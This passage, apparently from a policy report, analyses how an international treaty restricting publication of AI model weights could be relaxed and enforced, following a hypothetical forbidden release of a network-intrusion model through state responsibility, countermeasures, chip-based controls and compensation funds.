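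Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to relax limits. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

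Four months' notice of withdrawal is too short for a rule on publishing. A company could prepare a model during the notice period and upload it on the day its country left the treaty, and people in every member state could then download it. Twelve months' notice would give defenders more time, though it would not prevent the upload.

Members also need a way to respond to outsiders without leaving the treaty. The treaty could lift the restriction on a model once an equally capable one is public elsewhere, much as the American rule of January 2025 exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This would avoid holding back members' companies for no benefit. But it would also let a single outsider weaken the limits for everyone, so members should first confirm by testing that the two models are equally capable.

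If the members relax the treaty in stages, they should lift the restrictions on publishing weights last. If they have misjudged the danger, they can lower a training limit again or close a hosted service, but they cannot recall published weights.

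## A forbidden release: enforcement step by step

Even a treaty that all its members support can fail if one laboratory ignores the national law that implements it. The hypothetical case below involves four states, A, B, C and D, and follows such a breach from the upload to the claim for damages.

A private laboratory in A publishes the weights of a model that can break into defended company networks. The laboratory has given no notice and submitted no tests, so a treaty with the publishing clause proposed above forbids the release. D's intelligence service had warned A's government of the plan a week earlier. A repository in B offers the files for download, and a cloud company in C sells access to the model. Three weeks later, a criminal group in C fine-tunes a copy and shuts down hospitals in D for nine days, causing €1.3 billion in damage.

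B and D have joined the treaty, but C has not. In the first version of the case, A has also joined and has passed the required law, but its regulator has no staff. In the second version, A never joined and has no such law.

### Why the release is not A's own act

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted the general rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the final text. Courts treat much of the Articles' content as customary law, although the Articles are not a treaty.

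A state commits a wrongful act if its conduct, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. A company's conduct does not normally count as the state's. According to the commentary on the Articles, a state is responsible for its government organs and for people acting under their direction, instigation or control, while private people are responsible for what they do on their own account.

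The release would be A's own act if A's government had ordered or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. Praising it would not be enough. A city government is a state organ, so if Rio de Janeiro's administration published weights itself, that would count as Brazil's act. None of this applies to the laboratory in A, so D has to show that A's government failed to do something it was obliged to do. According to the commentary in IHRDA's database, when private people seize an embassy, the state is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it, but not for the seizure itself.

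If A is a party to the treaty, D has a strong case. A promised to forbid such releases but did not enforce its law against them, and it ignored a specific warning. A could not defend itself by arguing that its constitution protects publication, because a state's own law does not excuse a breach of international law.

D could complain as soon as the weights were online, without waiting for an attack. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that causes no damage. Other members could complain too, since the treaty protects an interest they all share.

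### The customary duty to prevent harm

If A never joined, D needs a rule that binds A anyway. The best candidate is due diligence, which three cases before the International Court of Justice help to define.

In **Corfu Channel (1949)**, the Court held Albania responsible after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but Albania must have known about them and did not warn the ships. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. D has better evidence, since it warned A directly.

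**Pulp Mills (2010).** Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. This includes "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing its rules. Uruguay had broken a treaty between them by not notifying Argentina, but Argentina did not prove harmful pollution. The judgment was Argentina's only remedy, and the mill already operating stayed open.

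**The climate opinion (2025).** The International Court of Justice applied the duty to greenhouse gases, which come from countless private sources and harm every country. A state has to use all reasonably available means to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. These means can include assessing risks, regulating companies, and notifying and consulting other states. More capable states have to do more. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it carries great authority.

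The opinion also lists granting fossil-fuel exploration licences as conduct that may be wrongful. By analogy, an official licence to publish dangerous weights would be A's own act, even though the laboratory uploaded them. If a state requires notice before publication, as China has begun to do, its inaction is harder to excuse because its officials knew about the release. A state might therefore prefer not to require notice. The law only partly discourages this, by also holding a state responsible for risks it should have known about.

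States disagree about whether the duty applies to software. Pulp Mills and the climate opinion concern the environment. France, Germany and Japan have said that states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have not accepted that such a rule exists. UN members have endorsed a similar norm, but only as voluntary. If A were the United States, D would be relying on a rule that A had openly questioned.

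A could also argue that publication harms nobody by itself. Pollution flows downstream on its own, whereas the criminals chose to attack. D's best reply is that A knew what the model could do and that someone was likely to use it that way. This reply would be more convincing if a published test had already shown that the model could do it. Under the climate opinion, states must be especially vigilant partly because science has established the danger beyond dispute, and evidence about a new model will rarely be that strong.

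Under customary law, D might also have to wait until its hospitals had failed. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, examines the duty for solar geoengineering, another new technology without its own treaty. Sulyok argues that a state can breach the duty before any harm occurs, but notes that no court had yet found such a breach.

Due diligence is easier to apply to B and C once D has told them about the files. Each government then knows which company is distributing the model and can order it to stop within a day, but by then many people will have copies.

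### D's remedies against A

| Remedy | A inside the treaty | A outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Claim before a court | Possible if the treaty gives a court jurisdiction | Needs A's consent, and rests on the disputed customary duty |
| Countermeasures | Lawful if D follows the procedure | Lawful only if A breached the customary duty |
| Suspension of the treaty | Possible after a serious breach | Nothing to suspend |
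| Security Council action | Possible without a veto | Possible without a veto |
| Trade measures | Easier if the treaty provides for them | Must fit an exception in trade law |

**Claims before a court.** The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Only the United Kingdom among the Security Council's permanent members accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, so a treaty on weights should include a clause granting it.

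A court could order A to close the laboratory's download page and enforce its law. It could not order A to restore the earlier situation, because nobody can retrieve the copies, so D would have to seek compensation. To award it, the International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. D would have to show that the criminals used this model and would probably not have had it if A had acted. A would have to pay even though others also contributed to the damage, but the award could shrink if the hospitals had negligently left known flaws unrepaired.

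Collecting the money can take much longer than winning the case. The Court awarded Britain about £844,000 for the ships and sailors in 1949, but Albania did not agree to a settlement until 1992.

**Countermeasures.** D could temporarily suspend landing rights that a treaty guarantees to A's airlines, but only to make A comply, not to punish it. D has to take four steps:

1. Call on A to stop the breach and repair the damage.
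2. Announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless D must act urgently to preserve its rights.
3. Keep the measure proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
4. End it once A has complied.

D's countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. D must also suspend them if the breach has ended and a court with binding powers is hearing the dispute. A can close the download page, prosecute the laboratory and pay compensation, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded, so D cannot make their recall a condition for lifting its countermeasures.

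D also could not justify breaking into the repository in B and deleting the files as a countermeasure against A, because a countermeasure suspends only obligations owed to the state responsible for the breach.

If A is outside the treaty and the customary duty turns out not to cover software, D's countermeasure would be unlawful. D would be safer taking unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as ending aid or refusing to sell A chips.

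**Suspending the treaty.** Countermeasures leave the treaty in place, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend it after a material breach. A material breach includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A specially affected party such as D can suspend the treaty between itself and A. The other parties can suspend or end it only by unanimous agreement. One release that A's regulator failed to stop might not be a material breach, but a refusal to enforce the law at all probably would be. Suspension puts pressure on A only if A would lose benefits the treaty provides, such as chips or access to other members' models. Otherwise, it mainly frees A from the duty D wants it to perform.

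**The Security Council.** The Council could impose sanctions on A in either version of the case, which would help considerably in the second. Any permanent member could veto them. A permanent member that is a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. Such a member can also block enforcement of a judgment, as the United States did in 1986 after losing a case to Nicaragua.

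**Trade measures.** A tariff on free weights would raise no money, so D would have to target A's other exports or the laboratory's paid services. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules normally forbid singling out one member's trade in this way. The security exception covers measures a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, but the United States maintains that each country decides for itself. A criminal attack on hospitals might not qualify unless it caused a serious crisis between A and D.

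D could also use the exception for protecting human life and health. That might justify a ban on the laboratory's hosted service, but a tariff on A's wine would not protect the hospitals. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so if A won its case, D could appeal and leave A without a binding ruling. A treaty on weights could authorise trade restrictions against non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. As a non-member, A could still challenge those restrictions.

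### Hosts, laboratory staff and attackers

Action against companies and people can be faster than action against A. B is in the treaty, so its regulator can order the repository to remove the files. C has no duty to act, but its cloud company may remove the model to keep its customers and bank accounts in D. D could ban its companies from buying from any host that offers the model. If the model was on the EU market, the EU's AI Office could also order the laboratory to recall it.

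D can also block websites. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government report on open models, notes that a country which bans open weights must keep its citizens from downloading them from countries that allow them. Blocks stop casual users, but a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, gets around most of them.

If A is in the treaty, its prosecutors can charge the laboratory's managers. D could request their extradition, but many countries do not extradite their own citizens. If A is outside the treaty, the managers have probably broken no law there, and extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. D could still charge them under its own law and arrest them if they visited. It could also freeze the laboratory's assets in D and forbid banks there to deal with the laboratory.

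The attackers are easier to pursue legally, because hacking is a crime in most countries. If C and D were parties to the Budapest Convention, D could ask C to preserve the cloud company's records for at least 60 days while it prepared a full request. Each country would have a contact point available around the clock. Copying even a very large model takes hours, but a full request can take months. A 2013 review for the US president found that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

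| Copy | Who can act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's download page in A | A's regulator, if A is a member | Removal, or no action if A is outside |
| Repository in B | B's regulator | Removal within days |
| Cloud service in C | C, or D through market pressure | Uncertain |
| File-sharing network | Nobody centrally | Stays available |
| Private copy at a law-abiding company in D | D's regulator | The company deletes it if asked |
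| Attackers' fine-tuned copy | Police in C, after identifying the group | Seizure, if they find every backup |

Whether A joined matters most before the upload and when prosecuting the laboratory. Stopping distribution afterwards depends more on whether B and C cooperate.

### Displacement and control through chips

*The Open Weight Paradox*, written in April 2026 by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that such restrictions may push use to places where nobody can audit it. People who lose access and have no supervised alternative turn to private machines, foreign providers and illegal suppliers. Countries with few advanced chips also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

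A survey and a smuggling case are good evidence that people evade bans, but not that bans fail to reduce use. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. Both are also indirect evidence, since the survey covers employers' rules on public tools and the smuggling case concerns hardware.

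Gomes would shift control to the chips that run models. In one design, called FlexHEG, a chip has a second processor in a tamper-proof case that checks whether its owner is following agreed rules and can prove this without revealing the model. Gomes proposes three initial rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of training runs above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on approved chips, which prevent unauthorised copying.
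- Chips report regularly that they comply, and lose some of their functions if they do not.

Offline machines could use licences that expire unless someone renews them. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system.

In the hypothetical case, these rules would help most with the cloud company in C, which needs many modern chips and replaces them regularly. They would do less about the criminals, because old chips without the controls will keep working for years and fine-tuning a model for attacks takes far too little computing to appear in the records. The rule for the most capable models also fits poorly with open release, since people without approved chips could not run those models. The controls are not ready for large models either. Most existing secure hardware uses ordinary processors, and AI chips are on average about twelve times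 as fast.

A government could also misuse the controls to watch researchers or shut down a rival's computers. Gomes therefore wants several states to approve any shutdown, with public records and rules that expire unless renewed. These safeguards would reduce abuse but slow the response to a release that spreads within hours. The smuggling case also weakens the argument for chip controls, since it shows that hardware gets past export rules too.

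MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disputes the claim that a ban would stop only honest users. Most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid other illegal goods. MacCarthy thinks the main gap in enforcement is services and customers abroad, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation and make access to the American market depend on following safety rules.

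MacCarthy gives no usage figures, but an American case offers some support. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and nobody could switch off. Its use fell sharply but did not stop. An appeals court later ruled that the Treasury could not block code that nobody owns or controls, and the sanctions ended in 2025. Sanctions on a published model, rather than on its developer, could meet the same objection.

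How much a fall in use reduces harm depends on who stops. In an invented example, 200 amateurs and 10 professional groups want to attack with the model, and each professional group does 50 times as much damage as an amateur. Blocking the main hosts stops 80% of the amateurs but only one professional group. The number of attackers falls 77%, from 210 to 49, but damage, counted in units of one amateur attack, falls only 30%, from 700 to 490. MacCarthy can therefore be right about use even if the professional groups that most worry governments carry on.

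Gomes and MacCarthy disagree less than it first appears. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and mainly objects to restrictions without a supervised alternative. D's government could order hosts to remove the model and still offer vetted hospitals and researchers supervised access to it.

### Compensation without a lawsuit between states

D's hospitals need money long before any court decides whether A broke international law. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to other dangerous industries for ways to compensate victims across borders.

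The closest precedent Tran examines is nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, a reactor's operator is liable even if it did nothing wrong, and victims claim only against the operator. This rule, called channelling, spares victims from working out which supplier was at fault. The convention and a supplementary convention together provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its state and €300 million from the member states jointly. Under such a scheme, the €1.3 billion in damage in D would use up the first two layers and take €100 million from the third.

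Oil spills have a different system, which began after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England in 1967. The shipowner is liable even if it was not at fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An international fund then pays additional compensation, using contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

| | Nuclear accidents (Paris system) | Oil spills (1992 conventions) |
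|---|---|---|
| Liable without fault | Reactor operator | Shipowner |
| Further money | The operator's state, then all members | Fund paid for by oil receivers |
| Deliberate attack by an outsider | Operator still liable for terrorism | Owner exempt, but the fund pays |
| Source outside the member states | Generally no cover | Cover if the damage is in a member state |
| Time limit | 10 years for property, 30 for personal injury | 3 years from the damage, 6 from the spill |

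The oil system seems the better template for open weights. If A is outside the treaty, its laboratory may have no insurance, and A has not promised to pay. A fund could still compensate the hospitals because the damage occurred in a member state. The oil fund pays even when nobody can identify the ship, as long as the oil came from one. A fund for AI could likewise pay when the publisher is anonymous. It would also need to cover deliberate attacks like the one on D's hospitals.

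Tran sees several obstacles to copying these schemes. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Reactor operators are usually large companies, but the business responsible for an AI system may be a start-up that cannot afford the insurance. Using public money could also leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits.

A levy on large hosts would reduce the last problem, though it would make careful hosts pay for careless publishers. The rate would also have to be high. If members' cloud companies earned €300 billion a year from AI, a 0.1% levy would raise €300 million a year, and the attack on D's hospitals would use up more than four years of that income.

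The fund should not require proof of fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people for serious vaccine injuries without making them prove the manufacturer was careless. Hospitals would still have to show that an AI model played a part in the attack, which is difficult when the attackers ran it on their own machines. The fund could pay the hospitals first and then try to recover the money from the laboratory or the criminals.
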